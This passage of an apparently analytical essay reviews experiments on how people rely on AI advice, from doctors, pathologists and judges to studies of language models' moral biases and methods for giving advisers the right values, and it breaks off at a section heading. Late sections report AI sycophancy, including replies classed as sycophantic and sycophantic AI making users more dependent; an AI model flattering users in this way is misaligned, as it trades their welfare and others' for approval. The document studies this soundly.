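If a person earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort, the last term in the formula is about 0.17. If she would be right 80 per cent of the time on her own, she should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65 per cent of the time. A doctor may be in a similar position, because her patient loses much more from a mistake than she does. The formula also shows why overreliance can fall when explanations are easy to check, which reduces the effort, or when rewards are higher, which makes the effort worthwhile.

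The researchers tested two kinds of bonus with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. One group received ordinary pay of 6 pence for each right answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen to identify the photograph themselves. The flat bonus was 3 pence on any photograph, while the targeted bonus was 6 pence and applied only when the AI had low confidence.

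| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus improved accuracy where human judgement was most useful. But it also increased mental load and slowed people down, so they correctly identified roughly one fewer photograph in the five minutes than people on ordinary pay. The flat bonus backfired because many people said they would solve the problem, then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the money. Holstein and colleagues note that a targeted bonus requires well-calibrated confidence. An employer would also need to know which answers were right.

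Rewards helped in the film experiments too, though not enough. People earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer. When every question came with a reminder of these rules, people with the AI got 16 per cent right instead of 11 and declined 8 per cent of the questions instead of 2. People without the AI declined 41 per cent under the same rules.

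### Training with feedback

Training avoids many of these drawbacks because it happens before the real work starts. A hospital could give its doctors old cases with known outcomes, let them decide with the adviser's help, and then tell them the right answer. In three experiments with detailed enough records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a more accurate AI if they had informative signals about when to do so.

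Training people to recognise a good adviser's mistakes is difficult in practice because the mistakes are rare. A doctor who trains on 100 ordinary cases with an adviser that is 98 per cent accurate will see about two errors, too few to learn what they look like. The hospital could pick cases where the adviser fails more often, but then she may come to distrust it and override good advice. The hospital would have to tell her how rare such errors are in ordinary use, and retrain her when a new version of the adviser fails in different ways.

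Another option is to divide the task between the person and the AI, so that the person doesn't have to check everything. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did better on both measures when they worked this way. This finding is as exploratory as the one about explanations, but it lends some support to Buijsman's proposal to give opaque systems a role further from the final decision.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

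Researchers testing whether explanations help people catch errors would have to separate the effect of an explanation's information from the effect of its persuasiveness. They could recruit people who make such decisions in their jobs, use real cases with known answers, keep the mistakes the AI system naturally makes, and randomly assign participants to six groups.

| What people see with the advice | With feedback in training | Without feedback |
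|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Confidence and fluent reasons that say nothing about this case | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Confidence and reasons that people can check against the file | Group 5 | Group 6 |

The empty reasons act as a placebo, which is needed because even randomly highlighted words improved accuracy in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

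After training, everyone would decide a new set of cases without feedback, with the option to refer a case to a colleague. The researchers would also measure how well the adviser and the staff each do alone. The main result would be the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, that gap was about 10 percentage points without explanations and 12 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

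If checkable reasons widen the gap between people's agreement with right and wrong advice more than empty reasons do, regulators have a practical case for requiring them. If they do so only after people get feedback, the rule should require training as well. If both kinds of reasons raise agreement with right and wrong advice alike, hospitals would do better to spend their money on testing and calibration.

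By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 1,500 decisions on wrong advice in each group to detect a rise from 40 to 45 per cent in the share of that advice people override. That means at least 150 people per group, each given ten wrong recommendations. The used-car experiment had 480 such decisions per group. The researchers should also repeat the larger experiment with an adviser that is right at least 95 per cent of the time, since people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

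## What happened when doctors, judges and officials took AI advice

In most of the experiments so far, members of the public worked on tasks such as pricing used cars, where a mistake cost them a few pence at most. Doctors and judges know far more about their work and must answer for their decisions, so they might be better at telling good advice from bad. Only the court studies below test this on real cases. The doctors and intelligence staff in the other studies worked on exam questions, written case histories, stored images or practice documents, where a wrong answer harmed nobody.

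### Physicians and their citations

Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, the medical assistant that cites its sources, by having 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then with CORA's answer and sources in view. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. It went up for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. Across the 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

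Because the physicians answered first, the researchers could measure both sides of appropriate reliance:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often a physician who was wrong switched to CORA's right answer. This happened in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3 per cent.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often a physician who was right kept her answer when CORA was wrong. This happened in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6 per cent.

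Someone who copied every answer would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignored CORA would score the reverse. The physicians were clearly using some judgement. But these are averages, and the scores differed greatly between answers whose citations the physician had judged supportive and the rest.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
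|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept her answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians accepted correct advice much more often, but they also rejected wrong advice much less often. In 15 of 23 cases, a physician gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. No passage could have proved a wrong answer, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that the passages covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question. Fok and Weld want explanations that people can check. These physicians did check, but recognizing that a passage is relevant is easier than judging whether it proves the answer.

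Trusting the citations was still generally reasonable. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8 per cent otherwise. The counts in the table suggest that physicians lost more accuracy by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. They failed to adopt a right answer 61 times and accepted a wrong one 17 times. CORA was right even in 50 of the 75 disagreements where no citation seemed to support it. A hospital might still worry more about the 17 cases where physicians accepted a wrong answer, because they would have done better without CORA.

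The citation effect is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. The 34.8 per cent in the bottom row comes from only 48 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely both to call a passage supportive and to switch. That could produce a similar table even if the citations persuaded nobody. The researchers propose a better experiment, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it.

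The 11.8-point rise in accuracy has a similar weakness. Everyone answered twice, and there was no comparison group that simply thought again or looked in a textbook, so some of the rise may have come from taking a second look.

### Advice before or after the doctor's own opinion

Randomised trials with a comparison group avoid that problem. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise several in *AI Consilium*. In an early one, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the harm.

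Later trials tested language models. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4, now a very old model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two workflows against conventional resources, one in which the AI gave the first opinion and one in which it gave the second. Both improved diagnosis, so the advice seems to help in either order, though the order could affect how much. Doctors working with the AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone in either this trial or the second GPT-4 trial.

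### Plans for lung cancer

A much larger study supports the same conclusion. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 250 physicians in China wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. Each physician wrote nine plans: three alone, three with a tool that searched a medical knowledge base, and three with an AI adviser that used the same knowledge base. A panel of 20 chief physicians had already listed what a good plan for each case should cover, and each plan received a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the list it covered.

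| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 53.4 |
| Physician with search | 61.1 |
| Physician with the AI adviser | 66.3 |

Physicians gained 12.9 points with the AI adviser and 7.7 with the search tool, which gave them the reference material behind the adviser without its reasoning. More than half of the adviser's benefit may therefore have come from access to the right documents.

The adviser's own plans, written in the same format, scored about 19 points higher than the average plan from doctors who had its help, and were shorter. Doctors evidently left out much of what the panel wanted even when the adviser could supply it. They may sometimes have had good reasons, since the score measures how much of the panel's list a plan covers, not whether a patient would live longer. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the adviser.

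### Pathologists and a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias among 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

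The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one common kind of test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, a specialist moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

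Without time pressure, the AI did bring estimates closer to the true percentage on average, reducing the distance from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Estimates can improve on average and still fall on the wrong side of the 25 per cent limit more often in cases near it. The 67 cases are therefore the better guide for a laboratory that cares mainly about the limit, while the average distance is more useful to one that needs the percentage itself.

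The specialists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. For example, a specialist who first estimates 20 per cent and then sees an AI estimate of 40 will settle on 30 if she weights the two equally, and a sample she would have rejected goes forward for testing. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one. Wrong advice did not overturn right answers more often under time pressure, but when it did overturn them, the final estimates were further from the truth than without a time limit.

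Experience helped a little. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, went with a drop of 0.06 in reliance. This implies a gap of only about 0.18 between beginners and people with more than 15 years.

The 38 harmful changes are 7 per cent of all the estimates made with AI help, so they don't show how often specialists gave in when the AI was wrong. By the same measure, Chanda and colleagues' physicians would score only 2 per cent (17 of 736), even though they gave in to wrong advice in about a third of the cases where they could have resisted it. Some of the 38 changes may also have nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and the same pathologist may give different answers two weeks apart, but no group repeated the task without help. Everyone saw the AI's explanations, which consisted of similar examples and marks on the cells it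 had detected, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

### Judges in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed judges the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of real bail hearings. The judge then decided whether the defendant had to deposit money with the court to be released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

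Judges agreed with the tool's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when they had not seen it, and in 75.5 per cent when they had. They required cash bail about equally often either way, in 25 to 26 per cent of cases, and their error rate did not change.

The researchers could work this out even though nobody knows how the defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it. Random selection makes the two groups of defendants alike, so the share who would offend if released without cash bail should be the same in both. It follows that

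change in errors = 2 × change in *F* + change in *C*,

where *F* is the share of all defendants who offend after release without cash bail and *C* is the share given cash bail. An error means either releasing someone who then offends or requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended.

Suppose that without the tool, judges give cash bail to 25 of every 100 defendants, and 10 of those they release offend. With the tool, they give cash bail to 26, and 9 of those they release offend. Both groups contain the same number of potential offenders, so judges with the tool give cash bail to one more of them. They give cash bail to only one more person in total, so the number of needless cash bail decisions stays the same. The formula gives 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, or one fewer error per 100 defendants.

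Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool on its own would have made more errors than the judges about missed court dates and new violent offences, and that it tended to require cash bail from people who didn't need it. The judges often overrode the tool, and they lost little by doing so.

A tool can change decisions for particular groups even when the average decision stays the same. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect. But it found signs that seeing the tool's output made judges more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky.

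### Judges in Utah

The latest results come from a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used the trial to test a new way of judging such tools. The judges worked from paper files without a hearing. In randomly selected cases, the file included a printout with the defendant's scores, the nine facts behind them, the past events those facts were based on, and a recommendation.

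This is about as readable as an adviser can be, but judges still rejected most of its recommendations to release people without cash bail. They released the defendant without cash bail in about 28 per cent of cases where they saw such a recommendation, and in 20 per cent of cases where one was made but they didn't see it. Overall, the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from 18 to 24 per cent. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports more widely that judges frequently ignore these tools, which has limited the tools' effect on money bail and detention.

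In Utah the judges were harsher than the tool's local recommendations, and in Wisconsin they were more lenient. When judges followed the tool more, releases therefore rose in Utah and barely changed in Wisconsin.

Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends partly on what cash bail does. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types.

| Rearrested without cash bail? | Rearrested with cash bail? | Effect of cash bail |
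|---|---|---|
| No | No | Needless |
| Yes | No | Prevents an offence |
| No | Yes | Leads to an offence |
| Yes | Yes | Prevents nothing |

A risk score predicts only whether a person would be rearrested if released without cash bail. Two people who would both be rearrested can get the same high score, although cash bail would prevent the rearrest of only one of them. Even with a perfect forecast, the judge would not know whether cash bail would make a difference, which is what she most needs to know.

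Whether judges should see the printout also depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a crime. If showing it to them led to five more releases without cash bail per 100 defendants and one more rearrest, that would be an improvement only if requiring cash bail from someone is more than a fifth as bad as a rearrest. Imai and colleagues compared real decisions under many such weightings, and the case for showing judges the printout generally grew stronger as they gave more weight to the harm of cash bail. When they gave it little weight, they often could not show from the data that the printout helped.

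The two court trials are the strongest evidence here on whether advice changes what professionals do. Like many workplace trials, they may understate the effect. In Utah, for example, the same judges decided cases with and without the printout, so a judge who had read hundreds of printouts might have started to apply the tool's criteria in her other cases. Both trials also tested the scores and recommendation as a package, so they can't show whether judges would have behaved differently without the list of facts.

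### Intelligence staff and six conflicting counts

One set of experiments varied how much information professionals saw about an AI's advice. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, asked analysts who work with satellite images to count the four-door cars in four blurry pictures. The analysts also received advice from what they believed was an AI. One group saw a single count, while the other saw a table of six models' counts, with statistics on how well each model fitted the data, and had been taught how to pick the best model.

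The 47 analysts who finished were off by 3.9 cars on average with the table and 6.1 with the single number. Yet answers given with the table were no closer to the AI's recommendation. People who saw only the single number wrongly thought they had relied on it more.

Hood generated the advice at random around the true count, so an individual recommendation was no guide to the right answer. The analysts with the table therefore can't have done better by following better advice. Hood suggests that they worked harder, which is plausible, although they were no more likely to finish the task.

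The table may also have helped by making the AI look unreliable. In the example Hood printed, the six models counted 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24 cars in the same picture, which gives anyone who sees it good reason to count the cars herself. Analysts could check a count only by looking at the picture, not by using the statistics. If this reading is right, the experiment is stronger evidence for showing people when models disagree than for giving them explanations in general.

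In a second experiment, agency staff looked for mistakes in written documents. They again made fewer errors with more detailed advice, but those who could choose how much detail to see did equally well with either version. About two-thirds of them chose the simple one. Having a choice also seemed to keep people interested, since 89 per cent of those who had one finished the task, compared with 45 per cent of those who didn't. Because so many people without a choice dropped out, those who stayed may have been unusually diligent, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

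### Skill, evidence and workflow

The AI's skill relative to the people it advised best explains whether their average performance improved. The lung-cancer adviser and CORA were both better than the physicians, and CORA answered 87.5 per cent of the 192 triple-rated questions correctly. In both studies the physicians improved but still did worse than the AI. In Wisconsin the judges were better than the tool, and seeing its advice did not help them. The pooled experiments show much the same pattern, with people gaining from a better adviser but seldom outperforming it.

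Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study used the same assistant throughout, yet they resisted nearly all of its wrong answers when the citations looked weak and few when the citations looked strong. The assistant's skill therefore does not explain which errors they accepted. If the apparent strength of the citations caused this difference, a hospital could raise average accuracy by buying a better model and still have doctors accept the errors that remain, because a better model may also be better at finding passages that look relevant.

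There is less evidence on workflow. AI advice helped whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion, and deciding first did not stop CORA's physicians from abandoning correct answers. Time pressure made pathologists rely on the AI slightly more. Access to good reference material, as in the lung-cancer study, seems to matter more than the order of advice or time pressure, though nobody has compared all three in one trial.

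The case for explanations is the weakest, mainly because few studies of professionals vary the explanations they give. Visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased advice, and Hood's more detailed output may have worked as a warning. Neither result rules out a benefit from reasons a doctor could check, such as a passage that proves the answer.

The effect of real responsibility is harder to assess, because only the judges had it. A judge may fear being blamed if someone she releases commits a crime, while nobody may notice if she demands cash bail needlessly. That would explain why Utah judges rejected so many recommendations for release. But Wisconsin judges, who presumably faced the same kind of blame, overrode the tool mostly to be more lenient. A court that adopts a risk score can't predict from the stakes alone how its judges will use it, so it would have to record which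 recommendations they reject and what happens afterwards.

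## Whether AI advisers can weigh values as the people they serve would

The Utah judges who rejected so many recommendations for release may have accepted the risk scores but cared more about preventing crime than the officials who wrote the local rules did. A better forecast would not settle this disagreement. Such a disagreement is harder to spot with a language model because nobody wrote down how much weight the model should give a crime or a week in jail, so researchers have to offer it choices and compare its answers with people's.

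### A preference for doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to advise on realistic moral dilemmas, or to answer as a person would. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study that compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models also tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same.

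*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Someone who wants the deer put down tells the friend to proceed in the first version and doesn't interfere in the second. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets the friend kill it in the second, so its choices depend on whether the driver has to act and not on what happens to the deer.

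The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-4o to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18 per cent. None of the 13 models is among today's strongest. The researchers had also picked scenarios likely to provoke the bias. The eight models in the main test averaged 30 per cent on these scenarios and 17 per cent on a random selection. No people answered the questions, so the results can't show whether the models are worse than the people they would advise.

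Another problem with the measure is that inaction is always the "no" answer, so a model that merely leans towards the word "no" would look as if it leaned towards doing nothing. Small changes of format can matter a great deal. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

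*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tried to separate a model's view from biases caused by how a question is asked. It put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. The largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from the words "yes" and "no" and their position. In several of the newest models, the usual check of flipping the question missed a bias towards one verdict that the fuller design revealed. When models wrote their decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results closely matched a separate graded measure of each model's view (the median correlation was 0.87). These models therefore seem to have fairly stable views on the dilemmas, but a hospital that makes its AI adviser answer "yes" or "no" may get a distorted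 version of them.

### One kidney and two patients

A stable view can still differ from the public's. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a case in which two patients need the same kidney. One patient drank heavily, smoked or took drugs, which may have contributed to the illness, and the other has no such history. The models could give the kidney to either patient or choose at random. The human answers used for comparison came from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

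| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Deciding by the habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the habit | 67.6% | 9.4% with extended reasoning, 24.7% without |

The models' judgments of who was responsible matched people's, but the models usually chose at random instead of basing the decision on responsibility. When they reasoned at length, most of those that rated the patient highly responsible mentioned this and then set it aside, citing fairness. The models also assigned the patient much less blame if he had no way of learning about the risk, while people's answers hardly changed.

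There is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets an organ, so I would not call this a failure of the models without further argument, and neither do Hosseini and colleagues. The models' position on ignorance of the risk looks easier to defend than the public's. But a doctor who reads in a model's output that a patient caused his own illness might expect its recommendation to reflect that, and it won't. The models also answered as simulated survey participants, so their answers might differ when a doctor asks for advice.

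*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports a similar leaning in cases about rare diseases, where models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. The researchers have not yet given the same cases to clinical ethicists.

### The price of a life in a news article

Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models have coherent values, which researchers can infer from many choices between two outcomes. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving a life, and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*:

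P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A has a value of 1.2, B has 0.2 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92 per cent of the time. The ratio of two values gives an exchange rate, such as how many dollars the model treats as equal to one life.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had the models choose between outcomes either in answer to a direct question or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad order of outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the exchange rates changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the monetary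 value of a life typically varied by a factor of nearly two.

A hospital can therefore use such a test to confirm that its adviser values a life above a small sum of money. But it can't assume that an exchange rate measured with bare questions still applies when the adviser drafts a memo for a funding committee.

A measured preference also does not necessarily act as a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports that, across seven models, rankings fitted to some of a model's choices predicted about 94 per cent of the rest. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, close to chance, but preferred the work done when the models were just urged to do well 76.8 per cent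 of the time. A result by Slama and colleagues, which the paper cites, is more worrying for AI advisers because the models' advice about donations did follow their preferences.

### Advice that people follow anyway

Inconsistent advice can do harm because it can sway people's judgement. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early test of this. ChatGPT had argued for sacrificing one person to save five on some occasions and against it on others. The researchers showed each of several hundred Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge such a case. People's judgements moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most thought they would have judged the same way without it.

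The effect on people may still hold, although the model is long out of date. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas.

### Right advice for the wrong reasons

The comparisons so far have been between a model's decisions and people's, but two people can make the same decision for different reasons and may then decide the next case differently. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people look for an adviser who shares their decisions or one who shares their reasons.

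The 121 participants, from the US and Britain, filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each a conflict between two values, and saw replies from three chatbots. In one dilemma, the user must choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation. The chatbots gave the following replies for someone who valued caring for others above achievement, according to the questionnaire.

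| What the adviser shares with the person | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and decision | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Each chatbot kept its role through all eight dilemmas, and for each dilemma people said which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. They most often picked the one that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. It led the chatbot that agreed on everything by 8 points and the one that agreed only on the decision by 10 points, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

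Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, and this time they could refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The chatbot that shared both their values and their decision gained 12.9 points on the earlier favourite, leaving no adviser clearly ahead.

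The rise from 12 to 38 per cent is the most reliable of these results, because people considered the same six tasks for consulting and for acting, whereas drafting involved different situations. The change in favourite is harder to interpret, since people had read the chatbots' replies to the dilemmas but had to guess how the chatbots would handle the new tasks. People with stronger values were also more wary. Those in the top third refused all drafting help 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the bottom third.

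Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked what she would actually do, so the chatbot with the "opposite" decision may have agreed with her. Someone who values friendship, for example, may still want to stay home before a big presentation. The design also left out a fourth chatbot, with the opposite decision and the other value. If people had liked that one too, the explanation would be that they preferred the decision, whatever the reason.

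### Whether a preferred adviser is a good one

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to show them an alternative that still respects what they care about. That would be a good reason to choose it. A less flattering possibility is that the chatbot gave people permission to do what they already wanted. For example, a user who doesn't feel like going to Maya's party now has an argument that staying home is the caring thing to do.

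Both explanations predict the same 40 per cent, but they have very different implications for the welfare of the user and of Maya. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people for their decision before and after the advice, then ask some weeks later whether they regretted it. They should ask the friends as well. The participants in this experiment made hypothetical choices and nobody followed up with them, so it shows which adviser people find appealing, but not whether that adviser is good for them.

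There is reason to doubt that AI advisers can weigh values as the people they serve would. Anthropic classed a quarter of Claude's replies about relationships as sycophantic. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the AI. An adviser that developers tune on users' choices could become more sycophantic while its ratings improve.

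This leaves three difficulties in giving an adviser the right values: what people say they prefer may not be good for them, groups disagree, and an adviser can please its user at other people's expense. The main methods address these difficulties to different degrees.

### Weights from the people affected

The most direct method is to ask people to make the choices and infer the weights from their answers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with a charity in Pittsburgh that passes donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff took part:

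1. Each person compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in facts such as poverty and distance from the donor.
2. An algorithm fitted a model of that person's priorities, which she could inspect and correct.
3. For each new donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients.
4. A vote combined the rankings into a short list, and a member of staff made the final choice.

The vote was a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose three voters rank X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above Z above X. With two points for first place and one for second, X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2. Most voters put X first, but Y wins because nobody put it last.

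Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the system made food distribution fairer. The system also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues applied the idea to kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). Members of the public chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and other health problems, and the researchers turned the choices into weights. The algorithm used these weights only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants, so the public's preferences could not reduce that number.

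That restriction is wise because elicited weights are unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues note that studies of choices about who should receive a kidney find substantial diversity and instability in individual answers. If someone gives a different answer next month, her answer is not a reliable guide even to her own values, let alone to anyone's welfare. Voting settles disagreements in favor of the larger group, or at least the less objectionable option. With two-thirds of people ready to put the heavy drinker second, a simple vote would do so every time, and heavy drinkers with kidney failure would be too few to change the result. Voting does protect strangers from a self-interested user if the strangers or people like them took part.

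### Voting on principles and talking them through

An adviser that answers any question can't have a weight for every possible fact, so developers usually give it written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues let about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They trained one model on the principles with broad support and compared it with a model trained on the developer's own. The public's model was about as capable and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. But people agree most easily on principles they haven't yet had to trade off against each other, and those who agree on a list may still disagree about the case of the woman who wanted an antibiotic for her trip.

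Discussion can explore such conflicts further. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on divisive questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

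Deliberation probably handles disagreement better than the other methods, and it gives people a chance to notice that what they first said isn't what they want. But its results depend on who takes part. It is also slow, so a developer may be tempted to ask a language model what the public thinks instead. Dolan (2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of others, so this shortcut would misrepresent the people least likely to be consulted.

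### Training on reasons

Agreed principles are useful only if they change what the model does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training it on documents about its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

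This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a model reasons that it can apply to new cases. But the test measured whether the model itself misbehaved, and an adviser that never misbehaves can still give too little weight to a patient's fear of surgery. In December, Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A hospital that had its adviser trained on a panel's decisions about kidneys would have to check separately whether the adviser applied the panel's priorities to hip replacements.

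Training can also introduce unintended biases. According to Dolan's 2025 report on Cheung and colleagues' work, the preference for inaction and for answering "no" appeared in a model tuned to be a chatbot but not in the same model before that tuning.

A cheaper option is to tell the model how to deliberate. Lee and colleagues tried four instructions on eight models, with these average results.

| Instruction | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent about the outcome |
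|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Having the models reason before answering helped, though part of the gain came from replacing a bias towards inaction with one towards action. Asking them for a tentative answer first made the results worse, perhaps because they then defended it. Telling them to imagine the reversed situation nearly doubled this bias, even though it seems like an obvious remedy.

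Training on principles does nothing by itself to close the gap between preferences and welfare or to resolve disagreement, since the model can only be as good as the principles it is trained on. Of these methods, it best protects people other than the user, because a developer can include duties to them that the user can't switch off.

### Asking the user first

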